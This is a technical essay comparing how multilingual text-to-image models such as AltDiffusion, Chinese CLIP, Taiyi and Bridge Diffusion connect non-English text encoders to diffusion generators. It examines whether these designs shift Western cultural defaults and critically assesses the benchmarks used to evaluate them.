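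In Kandinsky, a second network called the image prior first turns the text embedding into the kind of vector that CLIP's image encoder would give to a matching picture. The prior is a billion-parameter transformer that works by diffusion, like the U-Net, but on a single vector instead of a grid. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text embedding. The U-Net then receives both the predicted image vector and M-CLIP's embedding of the prompt. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained the prior and the U-Net and kept the text encoders, CLIP's image encoder and the image compressor frozen.

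This gives the generator one more place where a default can arise. The word "wedding" leaves the clothes open, but an image vector has to resemble that of an actual photograph, so the prior may produce a vector for a white gown before the U-Net starts. It is unclear how much knowledge of this sort the prior holds. In one experiment, the team replaced it with a single linear layer trained on 500 pictures of cats, and the system still drew an astronaut riding a horse. This suggests that much of what the prior does is shift text vectors towards image vectors in a general way, which requires no knowledge of weddings. But this was only one prompt, and people rated pictures from the full diffusion prior highest.

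The developers' descriptions conflict over what the prior receives. According to the paper, the prior's text and image embeddings come from English CLIP, and M-CLIP is a separate input to the U-Net. According to ai-forever's *kandinsky-2-1* page on a model-hosting site, the prior was trained on embeddings from a multilingual CLIP. If the paper is right, a Russian prompt reaches the prior through an encoder that barely handles Russian, and its meaning reaches the U-Net mainly through M-CLIP. If the hosting page is right, the prior and the direct input to the U-Net both depend on vectors distilled from English.

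That page also lists the U-Net's training data: 170 million image-caption pairs from LAION HighRes, a set of high-resolution web images. Neither the page nor the paper specifies the language of the captions, so we can't infer from Kandinsky's training which default to expect.

### Adapters that leave the U-Net alone

GlueGen trains no part of the generator and uses no images. Its adapter, GlueNet, has about 51 million parameters and converts XLM-R's sequence of vectors into an imitation of CLIP's. Qin and colleagues trained a GlueNet for each of five languages (Chinese, French, Spanish, Japanese and Italian) on about 2 million sentence pairs per language. The main loss is

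L = E ‖F_CLIP(x_en) − M(F_XLM-R(x))‖²

where x is the foreign sentence, x_en is its English counterpart and M is GlueNet. Unlike M-CLIP's loss, this one compares the vectors at every position. This is possible despite differences in word order because some of GlueNet's layers mix information across positions and can learn to move it to where CLIP would have put it. Giving more weight to the informative early positions improved the match between picture and caption in all five languages, though the test had only 100 image-caption pairs.

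GlueNet's training objective has two more terms. In one, a discriminator network learns to distinguish GlueNet's output from CLIP's, while GlueNet learns to make the two indistinguishable. In the other, a decoder learns to reconstruct XLM-R's original vectors from GlueNet's output, which discourages GlueNet from discarding information. Only the reconstruction term could preserve an association that XLM-R learned from, say, Chinese text. The objective's other two terms train GlueNet to remove such an association if English CLIP lacks it.

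PEA-Diffusion uses an adapter with only 6 million parameters to connect a CLIP encoder for the target language, such as Chinese CLIP, to a frozen U-Net. For each training image, one copy of the U-Net receives the English caption through the original encoder, and another receives the translated caption through the new encoder and the adapter. The loss is the squared difference between the two copies' noise estimates, plus a similar term for their intermediate layers. The embeddings can therefore differ as long as they have the same effect on the picture. In Chinese, this method averaged 1.02 on ImageReward, while matching the text encoders' outputs averaged −0.99.

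So far, PEA-Diffusion has trained the adapter to reproduce the English result. For Chinese, Ma and colleagues added images with captions about Chinese cultural subjects, which they considered too hard to translate well. For these images, they replaced the English comparison with the ordinary denoising loss. They still kept the U-Net's weights fixed, but backpropagated its errors on the Chinese images through it to update the adapter.

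The team trained the Chinese model with and without these captions. Adding them raised a Chinese CLIP similarity score from 0.246 to 0.261 on prompts about named cultural subjects, but lowered ImageReward on general prompts from 1.10 to 1.02. Both models used the same encoder and the same frozen U-Net, so the gain came from the added data and the loss applied to them. An adapter can evidently direct a U-Net towards things it can already draw but wouldn't have drawn for the translated prompt. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it can't make the U-Net draw things it couldn't draw before. The experiment also doesn't show what the model draws when a prompt names no culture.

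MuLan connects a frozen encoder to a frozen generator with an adapter of fewer than 20 million parameters. For Stable Diffusion, the adapter is a one-layer transformer with a set of learned queries. Each query collects information from the whole prompt and produces one output vector, so the U-Net always receives the same number of vectors however the tokenizer splits the text. Xing and colleagues trained the adapter with the denoising loss on English captions alone, which took 12 hours on eight processors for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The resulting system accepts prompts in more than 110 languages.

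The other languages work because the encoder, InternVL-LLaMA, was trained contrastively on images with captions in many languages. This training aligned the languages through shared images rather than translated sentences. Xing and colleagues compared both kinds of encoder on five non-English languages, scoring how well the generated images matched the prompts. The three encoders trained on parallel text scored between 33.2 and 34.7, and the two trained on images scored 36.1 and 37.8. InternVL-LLaMA also did the scoring, so its own score of 37.8 is suspect. The 36.1 is better evidence for training on images, because that encoder has the same XLM-R architecture as the three trained on text.

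### Which designs could learn another default

| Design | Multilingual or non-English encoder | Trained when connecting it | Frozen | Captions on those training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion-m9 | AltCLIP, nine languages | K and V matrices | Encoder, rest of U-Net | English, Chinese and other languages |
| AltDiffusion, 18 languages | XLM-R distilled from OpenCLIP | K and V matrices, then whole U-Net | Encoder | All 18 languages |
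| Kandinsky 2.1 | M-CLIP, beside English CLIP | Image prior and U-Net | Encoders | Not stated |
| GlueGen | XLM-R | GlueNet | Encoder, U-Net | No images |
| PEA-Diffusion (Chinese) | Chinese CLIP | Adapter | Encoder, U-Net | Chinese, translated and native |
| MuLan | InternVL-LLaMA | Adapter | Encoder, U-Net | English |

GlueGen should keep the English default, because its adapter copies English embeddings and its U-Net is unchanged. AltDiffusion's U-Net was trained partly on captioned images from Chinese web pages, so it could have learned a different default from those images.

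Native captions are not enough by themselves, however. A U-Net that minimises the denoising loss draws, roughly, from the mix of training images whose captions have the embedding it receives. If a perfect distillation has given "wedding" and शादी the same embedding, the U-Net learns one mix for both. With invented numbers, let 95% of the captions be English, with 80% of their weddings Western, and 5% Hindi, with 10% Western. The pooled share is

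0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765

The Hindi prompt and its English translation would then both give Western weddings about 77% of the time, so the Hindi captions would have shifted the default slightly for everyone. A Hindi prompt can produce the mix of weddings in the Hindi-captioned images only if its embedding carries some trace of the language. AltDiffusion's encoder probably leaves such a trace, because its loss, like AltCLIP's, set a target for only one token position.

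AltDiffusion's results don't isolate the encoder's effect. Ye and colleagues compare AltDiffusion with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on translated prompts, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different encoder and didn't receive the 750,000 steps of further training on other images. They credit the large multilingual training set for AltDiffusion's handling of cultural subjects. This is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the images or the aesthetic filter. A fairer control would repeat the same training on the same images with every caption translated into English.

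MuLan provides a cleaner test of an encoder because it keeps the original U-Net and its adapter was trained only on English captions. If a Hindi prompt and its exact English translation produce different mixes of wedding styles, the difference must start in the encoder's embeddings.

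## What changes when the encoder learns from captions written in the language itself?

A distilled encoder learns the Chinese word 婚礼 (wedding) from English sentences about weddings. An encoder can instead learn it as CLIP learned "wedding", by contrastive training on photographs with captions written by Chinese speakers. This takes far more data, because every caption needs its picture, but the training doesn't pull the word towards an English vector.

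The contrastive loss determines what such an encoder should learn. Let p(x|i) be the chance that someone who publishes picture i gives it the caption x. If training lowers the loss as far as it can go, the scores of two pictures a and b for the same caption differ by

s(a,x) − s(b,x) = T · log [ p(x|a) / p(x|b) ]

where T is the scaling constant in the loss. Real encoders only approximate this, since their scores are angles between vectors of limited length.

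Suppose, with invented numbers, that English speakers caption 90% of white-gown weddings simply "wedding", but only 30% of Chinese ceremonies, because they usually add "Chinese". The white gown then scores higher for "wedding" by T·log 3. If Chinese speakers have the opposite habit, the Chinese ceremony scores higher for 婚礼 by the same amount. The number of pictures of each kind doesn't affect these differences. Native captions can therefore change which pictures fit a word best, but the encoder doesn't learn from them how common each kind of wedding is.

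### Chinese CLIP

Alibaba's Chinese CLIP was trained this way, but not from scratch. In *Chinese CLIP*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) took the image encoder's initial weights from OpenAI's English CLIP. The text encoder's came from a Chinese version of RoBERTa, a language model, so that half of the system started with nothing from English CLIP.

Training then had two stages. In the first, the team froze the image encoder and trained only the text encoder, until longer training brought no clear improvement. The Chinese text encoder had then learned to match pictures as English CLIP represents them. If CLIP had never learned from English captions to distinguish two Chinese festivals, their photographs might have nearly the same vector, and training the text encoder on Chinese captions could not separate them. In the second stage, the team unfroze the image encoder and trained both encoders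 together, so that the image encoder could also learn from the Chinese data.

Yang and colleagues trained on about 200 million image-caption pairs. Around 108 million came from the Chinese part of LAION-5B and 72 million from the collection that *Wukong* (2022) introduced. They added about 20 million of Alibaba's own pairs and some captions translated from English datasets, so most but not all of the training text was originally written in Chinese.

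English CLIP also influenced the selection. The team discarded LAION pairs if M-CLIP, which learned its vectors from English CLIP, gave the picture and caption a similarity below 0.26. This filter removes many mismatched pairs, but it could also remove a correctly captioned picture of a custom that English CLIP barely recognises. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Experiments with a smaller Chinese CLIP model suggest where starting from English CLIP helps. Training from scratch did much worse on all three retrieval tests. Freezing the image encoder at first clearly helped on the two tests with captions translated from English, but skipping that stage worked slightly better on MUGE, a test built from Chinese shopping sites. English CLIP's image encoder seems to be most useful for the kinds of pictures that English speakers had captioned. Chinese CLIP also did far better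 on MUGE than English CLIP with machine translation, though part of that gap may arise because product listings are full of names that translate badly.

Chen and colleagues found that the native approach weakens performance in English. Chinese CLIP classified 53.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly with Chinese class names but only 32.5% with English ones, less than half of English CLIP's score. In Chinese, AltCLIP's lead over Chinese CLIP was smaller in retrieval with translated captions than in classification. On one retrieval test, Chinese CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 68.0% of captions, compared with 63.7% for AltCLIP after distillation and 69.8% after its own contrastive stage.

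ImageNet's classes lean towards the English-speaking world, so these scores may understate what Chinese CLIP learned. Its low English score still makes cultural defaults harder to study. A researcher can give AltCLIP a Chinese prompt and its English translation and compare the pictures, but with Chinese CLIP the English prompt may fail because the encoder handles English poorly.

### Generators built on native encoders

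A native encoder still needs a generator, and most teams reused an existing one. In *Bridge Diffusion Model* (2025), Liu, Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese company 360 argue that training a Chinese generator from scratch would remove the English bias, but the many add-ons written for Stable Diffusion would not work with it. Teams' designs differ in how much of the English-trained U-Net they keep.

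| Generator | Source of the text encoder | Original U-Net | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiyi, Chinese | Chinese captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text encoder only |
| Taiyi, bilingual | Chinese captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text encoder, then everything |
| Japanese Stable Diffusion | Japanese captions | Stable Diffusion | Text encoder, then encoder and U-Net |
| Taiyi-Diffusion-XL | English CLIP, retrained in both languages | Stable Diffusion XL | Encoder and U-Net |
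| Bridge Diffusion Model | Chinese CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A copy of the U-Net beside the frozen original |

The Chinese Taiyi model takes its text encoder from Taiyi-CLIP. *Fengshenbang 1.0* (2022) reports that the developers built Taiyi-CLIP by training a Chinese RoBERTa on native image-caption pairs while keeping OpenAI's image encoder frozen. According to IDEA-CCNL's model card for *Taiyi-Stable-Diffusion-1B-Chinese-v0.1*, the group then connected the text encoder to Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training it on 20 million filtered Chinese pairs. They froze the rest of the model, including the whole U-Net, to preserve its ability to generate images.

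A model can avoid a Western default even if its U-Net is frozen. Like PEA-Diffusion's adapter, an encoder trained on Chinese photographs with the usual denoising loss can steer the U-Net towards things it can already generate. Training could lower the loss by giving 婚礼 ("wedding") an embedding that works like the one for "Chinese wedding", which distillation would penalise.

For the bilingual version, IDEA-CCNL's *Taiyi Stable Diffusion 1B Chinese EN v0.1*, the group repeated this stage for 80 hours on eight processors. They then unfroze the whole model and trained it for another 100 hours to adapt the U-Net to Chinese prompts. This was short compared with AltDiffusion's 19 days on 64 processors, and most of the U-Net's ability to generate images presumably still came from training on English-captioned images.

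The Japanese company rinna used the same two steps and published a picture from each. Its *Japanese Stable Diffusion* gives mainly cultural reasons for native training. Stable Diffusion's pictures tended towards Western culture, and rinna wanted a model that understood Japanese identity, slang and proper nouns. Rinna's example is サラリーマン ("salary man"), a Japanese word built from English for a male office worker, usually imagined in a suit.

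Part of rinna's solution was a new tokenizer. CLIP's tokenizer breaks the prompt サラリーマン 油絵 (salary man, oil painting) into 12 fragments of characters, which makes it hard for an encoder to learn what the words mean. rinna's tokenizer splits it into five pieces, one of which is the whole word サラリーマン.

The company rinna collected about 100 million images with Japanese captions, a twentieth of the amount used to train Stable Diffusion. It first trained the Japanese encoder with the image network frozen. The model then generated a businessman, as prompted, but with a Western face. After rinna trained the encoder and the image network together, the model generated a businessman with a Japanese face.

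According to rinna, the first model could not draw Japanese-style pictures because the image network had not changed, but that explanation is too strong. The original network could presumably draw a Japanese man when an English prompt specified one, and a well-trained encoder could have used that ability. The encoder may have needed longer training, or the same prompt may produce both Western and Japanese faces, and the example happened to show a Western one. The prompt is also a borderline case for a cultural default, since "salary man" is itself a Japanese idea.

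Later models start from Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. Stability AI made a Japanese version by fitting it with one Japanese text encoder and lightly fine-tuning the rest, aiming to add Japanese culture without losing the original's range.

For *Taiyi-Diffusion-XL*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from English CLIP. They added frequent Chinese characters to its vocabulary and continued the contrastive training in both languages, which avoided Chinese CLIP's loss of English. On one English test, their encoder ranked the right image first for 75.7% of captions, compared with 65.0% for the original CLIP. They then trained the encoder and the U-Net together.

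Many of the captions in this project were written by a vision-language model rather than by Chinese speakers. The model worked from the picture, its web caption and an instruction in Chinese or English to describe the image in detail. The resulting captions are fuller, but they may not reflect what a Chinese speaker would leave unsaid, which matters most for a default. When a detailed wedding caption mentions the red dress, the image model has fewer examples from which to learn to include one when the prompt says only 婚礼 ("wedding").

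PAI-Diffusion, another Alibaba project, uses its own encoder instead of Chinese CLIP. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained it on Wukong's 100 million pairs and a large database of facts in Chinese. The U-Nets have the same architecture as those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but the paper doesn't specify whether they started from the same weights. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions for subjects such as Chinese food and paintings to accompany poems, which suggests they didn't expect the general model to draw these well enough.

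### Does a Chinese default replace the Western one?

The Taiyi, PAI-Diffusion and Japanese Stable Diffusion releases include only sample images as evidence of the models' cultural defaults. Liu and colleagues measured these defaults in Bridge Diffusion Model, which uses Chinese CLIP.

Liu and colleagues' generator runs two U-Nets side by side. One is the frozen U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose English encoder receives an empty prompt. The other starts as a copy of it, receives the Chinese prompt through Chinese CLIP, and shifts the frozen network's internal states towards what the prompt describes. They trained the copy on about a billion image-text pairs, most of them Chinese. Training failed whenever they also gave the English encoder a prompt, because the English prompt's effect on the picture overwhelmed the Chinese branch.

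To test the default, they asked a GPT model for 25 general prompts about people, traditional architecture, food and festivals. They generated 750 images with their own model and with Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion that was also the frozen half of their model in this test. They then used CLIP to score how well the images matched the words "Chinese" and "Caucasian".

In all four categories, images from Realistic Vision, the English generator, matched "Caucasian" better than "Chinese", while the Chinese model's images showed the opposite pattern. The difference between the models was largest for festivals, where Realistic Vision scored 19.20 for "Chinese" and 24.03 for "Caucasian", and the Chinese model scored 23.75 and 20.77. It was much smaller for people, where Realistic Vision scored 22.86 for "Chinese" and 23.24 for "Caucasian", and the Chinese model scored 23.48 and 22.05.

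The direction is consistent, so it is reasonable to conclude that this system's default became more Chinese, but it is hard to say by how much. We can't tell from an average score how many of the pictures looked Chinese, and "Caucasian" is an odd label for buildings or food. If the scoring model was an English CLIP, the score also depends on what English captions call Chinese, so a picture full of red lanterns could score higher than one of an ordinary street in Chengdu. Liu and colleagues don't list the prompts in the paper, and prompts about festivals or traditional architecture may lead to more distinctive images.

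This comparison can't show that the encoder caused the change either, because the Chinese model has a second U-Net and a billion further training pairs as well as a new encoder. Liu and colleagues added a tool that controls the picture's composition and noted that the people in the results were of East Asian descent, consistent with the training data. As with AltDiffusion, there is no control model trained the same way on the same captions translated into English.

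### The same photographs with the captions translated

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) ran that control on recognition models, which match pictures with text rather than generate images. It trained versions of SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, on three sets of pairs from a large collection of captioned web images: pairs with English captions only, pairs from the whole world with their original captions, and the same worldwide pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three copies of each kind to see how much the results varied by chance.

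The figures below are percentages correct. In the last row, a simple classifier predicted the country of a photograph after being trained on up to 25 examples from each country.

| Test | English only | Worldwide, original captions | Worldwide, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Country of a photograph | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

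Filtering for English captions made the models worse at recognizing places and objects from the rest of the world. Models trained only on English captions misidentified Tehran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. The filter also reduced accuracy most on photographs from poorer homes. For household objects, the gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest homes was 32.5 points with English captions and 27.4 with translated captions from around the world. Models trained with the filter scored higher on ImageNet, which helps to explain why developers kept using it.

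The language of the captions mattered much less than the choice of pictures. Translating the captions into English increased the gains on landmarks and objects. Part of that increase is an artefact, because the tests used English labels, which favour a model trained on English text. Identifying the country in a photograph avoids this bias because it uses only the image encoder, and on that task models trained on the original and translated captions performed about equally well.

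Native training normally combines captions in a language with pictures from the people who speak it. Translating the captions into English changes the language but keeps what people around the world wrote about their own pictures. If a Chinese speaker captions a local wedding 婚礼, the translation is just "wedding", without the adjective that an English speaker would have added. Training on such translations could therefore make the English word less closely associated with Western weddings. A generator trained on worldwide pictures with translated captions might change its default for English prompts too.

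Pouget and colleagues also tested models that get worldwide data only late in training, as Chinese CLIP and Japanese Stable Diffusion do. They conclude that a model that starts on English data does not catch up. But its accuracy on landmarks was 46.2% with worldwide data for the last sixth of training and 49.2% with the last third, almost the same as with worldwide data throughout. An English start may therefore be less of a handicap than they suggest, if the later training is long enough. Bilingual Taiyi had much less later training, at 180 hours per processor on 20 million pairs.

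Retrieval scores could not have revealed any of this. On XM3600, a set of photographs with captions in 36 languages, the three kinds of model scored about equally well with English captions. Pouget and colleagues looked at the photographs and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 photographs from the Arab world, 12 showed cars. High retrieval scores are therefore weak evidence that a multilingual encoder has learned much about other cultures.

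Caption-retrieval tests show whether an encoder understands a language at all, and training on captions from around the world has not made MetaCLIP 2 equally good at every language. Meta released the model in 2025, and *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) tested it on XM3600. In languages with plenty of training data, MetaCLIP 2 ranked the right caption first for 79.8% of images. The average was 44.1% in five languages with little data, and the score in Swahili was 22.1%.

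The study then located part of the failure inside the text encoder. A few layers before the output, the researchers replaced the internal state at the Swahili caption's end marker with the state from the matching English caption. Accuracy in Swahili rose to 69.1%. A state from a random English caption lowered accuracy, so the improvement came from the caption's meaning. Evidently the image encoder recognised the pictures, but the text encoder misplaced the Swahili captions in the shared embedding space. The repair has a drawback for cultural defaults, because it makes Swahili more accurate by substituting an English representation.

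### From recognising a wedding to drawing one

Recognition tests can show that an encoder fails to distinguish two things. If its text vectors for two ceremonies are the same, a generator that relies on them can't draw the right one on request. Good recognition is weaker evidence of what a generator can draw, partly because some of it comes from a network the generator doesn't use. Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, while the large gains in naming a photograph's country were in SigLIP's image encoder. Such gains might benefit Kandinsky more directly, because its prior predicts image vectors.

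There is also a difference between what the two tasks require. A recognition model needs p(x|i), how well a caption fits a given picture. A generator needs p(i|x), how often to draw each picture for a given prompt, and by Bayes' rule

p(i|x) ∝ p(x|i) · p(i)

The last term is how common that kind of picture is among everything the generator draws, which depends on its training images. Suppose 95% of a U-Net's wedding pictures show white gowns and 5% show red Chinese dresses. If the encoder scores both as equally good matches for 婚礼, the prompt produces white gowns 95% of the time. If it scores the red dress as three times as good a match, the share of white gowns falls only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 3), or about 86%.

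Guidance, which multiplies the prompt's influence on each step, can reverse that result. At a strength of nine, which Ye and colleagues used for AltDiffusion, the factor of three is raised to roughly the ninth power, giving almost 20,000, and nearly every bride would wear red. The same encoder could thus leave a Western default almost intact or replace it with an equally uniform Chinese one, depending on the guidance strength, which recognition tests never involve.

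## Do these models draw named cultural subjects better than translation does?

The main argument against translating a prompt into English is that translators mishandle names. Ye and colleagues give the example of the painter Qi Baishi (齐白石), whose given name consists of the characters for "white" and "stone". A translator may turn a request for one of his landscapes into one for a landscape with a white stone. Ma and colleagues mention hongshao shizi tou, a dish of large pork meatballs, which can become "braised lion head".

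A multilingual encoder processes the Chinese name directly, which avoids translation errors when the prompt is entered. But a distilled encoder learned its Chinese from translated sentence pairs, so its vectors may already contain similar errors.

Many services still translate prompts before generating images. When Urman and colleagues submitted prompts in several languages to commercial generators, Imagen 4 and DALL-E 3 returned every rewritten prompt in English, while GPT-Image-1.5 translated only some prompts. *NeoBabel* (2025), which introduces a generator for six languages, also describes translation as the typical approach.

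### AltDiffusion's own test

Ye and colleagues built a test called MC-18, with 50 prompts in each of AltDiffusion's 18 languages. The prompts are about paintings, literature, festivals, food, clothing and landmarks. The team picked representative subjects for each language, had ChatGPT write prompts about them, and asked crowd workers to select the suitable ones.

AltDiffusion received each prompt in its original language. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model the team had started from, received English translations produced by NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. Three annotators per language, all familiar with the culture, rated both pictures for each prompt from 1 to 5 for cultural accuracy and for match with the text. They then chose the better picture or judged the two equal.

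If AltDiffusion wins A comparisons, Stable Diffusion wins B and C are ties, AltDiffusion's share is

(A + 0.5·C) / (A + B + C)

For example, a model with a hypothetical 20 wins, 12 losses and 18 ties would score (20 + 9) / 50 = 0.58, counting each tie as half a win. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference, so 0.58 means the model won only eight more of the 50 comparisons than it lost.

AltDiffusion's share was above 0.5 in all 17 languages scored (English needs no translation), but its lead varied greatly. Its share was 0.769 in Chinese, 0.757 in Japanese and 0.698 in German. It was between 0.60 and 0.65 in Thai, Ukrainian, Portuguese, Arabic and Korean, and 0.565 in Italian. In the other eight languages it was below 0.56, including French (0.527), Hindi (0.523) and Turkish (0.510).

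With 50 prompts and no ties, the standard error is about 0.07, so there is no clear preference in any of those eight languages taken alone. The overall direction is stronger evidence, because if the two systems were equally good in every language, all 17 shares would be above 0.5 only about once in 131,000 tries.

AltDiffusion's average rating for cultural accuracy in Chinese was 4.125, compared with 3.356 for Stable Diffusion. In French, the two were nearly tied at 4.655 and 4.652. In Hindi, both were close to 4.8, which left almost no room for improvement.

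Differences between the prompts may account for part of this spread. The published Chinese examples include the painter Qi Baishi and a line of classical verse. For a landscape by another painter, Zhang Daqian, AltDiffusion produced an image in a traditional Chinese style, while Stable Diffusion produced an oil painting. The Spanish examples include subjects that are hard to mistranslate, such as the Royal Palace of Madrid and an omelette that the prompt describes as potatoes and eggs. One Spanish literature prompt describes a rocky canyon and names nothing Spanish.

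MC-18's prompts name their subjects, so it doesn't measure cultural defaults. CultureBench, from *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), is more useful for that.

### Could translation errors explain the lead?

AltDiffusion differs from the translation baseline in three ways. It has a multilingual encoder, its U-Net was trained for 750,000 further steps, and its prompts weren't translated with NLLB.

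A simple calculation shows how much the translator would have to explain. Suppose the annotators had no preference when the translation was right and always preferred AltDiffusion when it was wrong. If a fraction e of the translations were wrong, AltDiffusion's share would be

e + 0.5·(1 − e) = 0.5 + e/2

Errors in about 5% of the prompts would then be enough to explain the Hindi result, but the Chinese result would require errors in 54%. That seems too many, even for prompts about painters and poems, since several of the prompts describe the subject they name. The zongzi prompt, for example, describes glutinous rice around a filling, tied up in bamboo leaves.

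Some evidence on translation error rates comes from a test of ordinary words. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) translated 193 nouns for things one can photograph, such as "dog" and "airplane", into six languages with four commercial programs and a multilingual dictionary network. In *Lost in Translation?*, Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024) checked three of the lists by hand and marked 4.7% of the Spanish translations, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese as possible errors. For example, "rock" had been translated into Japanese as rock music, and "table" into Chinese as a spreadsheet. Some of the other possible errors were minor, such as a Chinese word closer to "dad" than "father".

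Single words are harder to translate than sentences because they have no context, while names are harder than common nouns, so these rates are only a rough guide to MC-18. They still make 54% look implausible. Translation errors could explain AltDiffusion's small leads, but probably not its large ones in Chinese and Japanese.

The same list of nouns shows how well an encoder handles words in other languages. Saxon and Wang generated ten pictures for each noun in each language, using nine generators. They called a generator's pictures correct if they resembled the pictures it drew for the English noun:

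X = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(F(Iᵢ), F(Eⱼ))

Here Iᵢ is a picture generated from the word in another language, such as Chinese, Eⱼ is one generated from the English word, n is the number of pictures per word, and F is CLIP's image encoder. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for AltDiffusion-m9 and for Stable Diffusion 2 without translation.

| Language of the noun | AltDiffusion-m9 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
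|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 55 | 34 |
| Japanese | 55 | 31 |
| Spanish | 59 | 54 |
| German | 49 | 51 |
| English | 64 | 76 |

The multilingual encoder made Chinese and Japanese words usable, but translation would have done so too. A translator that got every noun right would give Stable Diffusion 2 the English word, so the model would score 76 in any language.

Because of how the test defines correctness, a high score also means that the generator draws the English concept when prompted with a word in another language. AltDiffusion's score would fall if it drew a Chinese-style kitchen for the Chinese word and an American one for the English word.

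Saxon, Luo and their co-workers found that translation errors had made AltDiffusion look worse than it was. They generated pictures from the faulty words and from corrected ones. In all three languages, corrections that brought a word closer to the English meaning also tended to bring AltDiffusion's pictures closer to the English ones (correlations of 0.725 to 0.895). Correcting the Chinese word for "suit", which had meant "to be suitable", raised its score by 0.32. Stable Diffusion showed no significant relationship in Chinese or Japanese, presumably because it couldn't use the correct word either.

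### What the further training may have done

The second test from Ye and colleagues, MG-18, helps separate the effects of translation and training because it includes English. It has 7,000 captioned images of general subjects per language, taken from XM3600 and Wikipedia. They again compared AltDiffusion to Stable Diffusion 2.1 with NLLB, and used a multilingual CLIP to score how well each picture matched the original caption.

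AltDiffusion scored higher in every language. In Chinese, it scored 0.350 against 0.317, and the median gain over the 17 languages that needed translation was 0.032. But the gain was 0.033 in English, which needed no translation. So much of the improvement must come from something other than avoiding translation, and the further training is an obvious candidate.

The gain may also depend on the captions. On 10,000 captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, AltDiffusion's English advantage disappeared (0.335 against 0.337). MG-18 may suit AltDiffusion better because the team had removed image-caption pairs that AltCLIP scored as poor matches, and AltDiffusion's encoder was trained by AltCLIP's method. The CLIP model used for scoring is also related to AltDiffusion, since its text encoder is an XLM-R too and it was trained on LAION-5B, as was AltDiffusion's U-Net.

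The gain in Spanish was 0.097, the largest after Thai, although Spanish is an easy language for translation programs. Stable Diffusion scored only 0.260 in Spanish, compared with 0.341 in French. But when Xing and colleagues gave NLLB-translated captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Spanish and French scored almost the same (37.4 and 37.6), so something probably went wrong with the Spanish baseline in MG-18.

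The other main measure was FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector. One then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set, and

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where r stands for real, g for generated and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. Since FID compares whole sets, a generator could give every prompt somebody else's picture and keep the same score.

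AltDiffusion had a worse FID in 17 of the 18 languages, usually by one to two points (20.32 against 18.51 in Chinese). The exception was Spanish, where the baseline is doubtful. English was also worse, by one point, so the prompt's language is unlikely to be the cause. AltDiffusion was trained on pictures selected for their beauty, which may have made its images less like ordinary photographs.

Ye and colleagues also compared AltDiffusion with generators built on native encoders. On Chinese captions, AltDiffusion scored 0.350 for similarity, against 0.276 for the Chinese Taiyi and 0.259 for the bilingual Taiyi. On Japanese captions, it scored 0.356, against 0.278 for Japanese Stable Diffusion. Each of these leads is more than a quarter, but Xing and colleagues, using InternVL-LLaMA's similarity score, found AltDiffusion only 6% ahead of the Chinese Taiyi (39.0 against 36.8). Both comparisons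 used general captions, so they don't show whether Taiyi draws a named subject such as Qi Baishi better than AltDiffusion does.

Whether a multilingual model beats translation can even depend on the judge. Xing and colleagues compared AltDiffusion in 12 languages with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer PixArt-α, two English generators paired with Google Translate. AltDiffusion scored 38.8 with InternVL-LLaMA, ahead of Stable Diffusion at 36.9 but behind PixArt at 39.7. When GPT-4o checked whether each picture showed what its caption described, AltDiffusion came last at 0.58, behind Stable Diffusion at 0.61 and PixArt at 0.75.

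The choice of translator also affects the comparison. Changing only the translator from NLLB to Google raised PixArt's Arabic score from 35.6 to 39.0, as measured by InternVL-LLaMA. AltDiffusion scored 38.3, so it beat PixArt with NLLB but not with Google. MC-18 used only NLLB.

### The same generator with and without translation

A fairer test keeps the generator fixed and changes only the language of the prompt. *When Cultures Meet* did this by having AltDiffusion draw a person from one of five countries at one of 25 landmarks, such as a Vietnamese girl in traditional dress at the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper contains 9,000 pictures and includes a version of FLUX, an English-language generator, prompted only in English.

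AltDiffusion's average alignment score was 0.30 with English prompts and 0.20 across the other four languages, with Hindi lowest at 0.14. The score is CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption, and normally uses English CLIP. If the study scored pictures from Hindi prompts against Hindi captions, the score may be low because CLIP processed the text poorly. Spanish and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet, scored about the same as English in one breakdown, which would fit this explanation.

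A second score measured how much the alignment fell when the researchers replaced the landmark's name in the caption with another. The other languages did better than English on this score, at 0.62 against 0.52. The researchers suggest that multilingual prompts may carry more culturally specific information. That explanation is surprising because Google Translate had produced those prompts from English ones. Using translated prompts also meant that the test couldn't show any benefit from avoiding translation, and the word-list errors show how translating from English can hurt a multilingual model.

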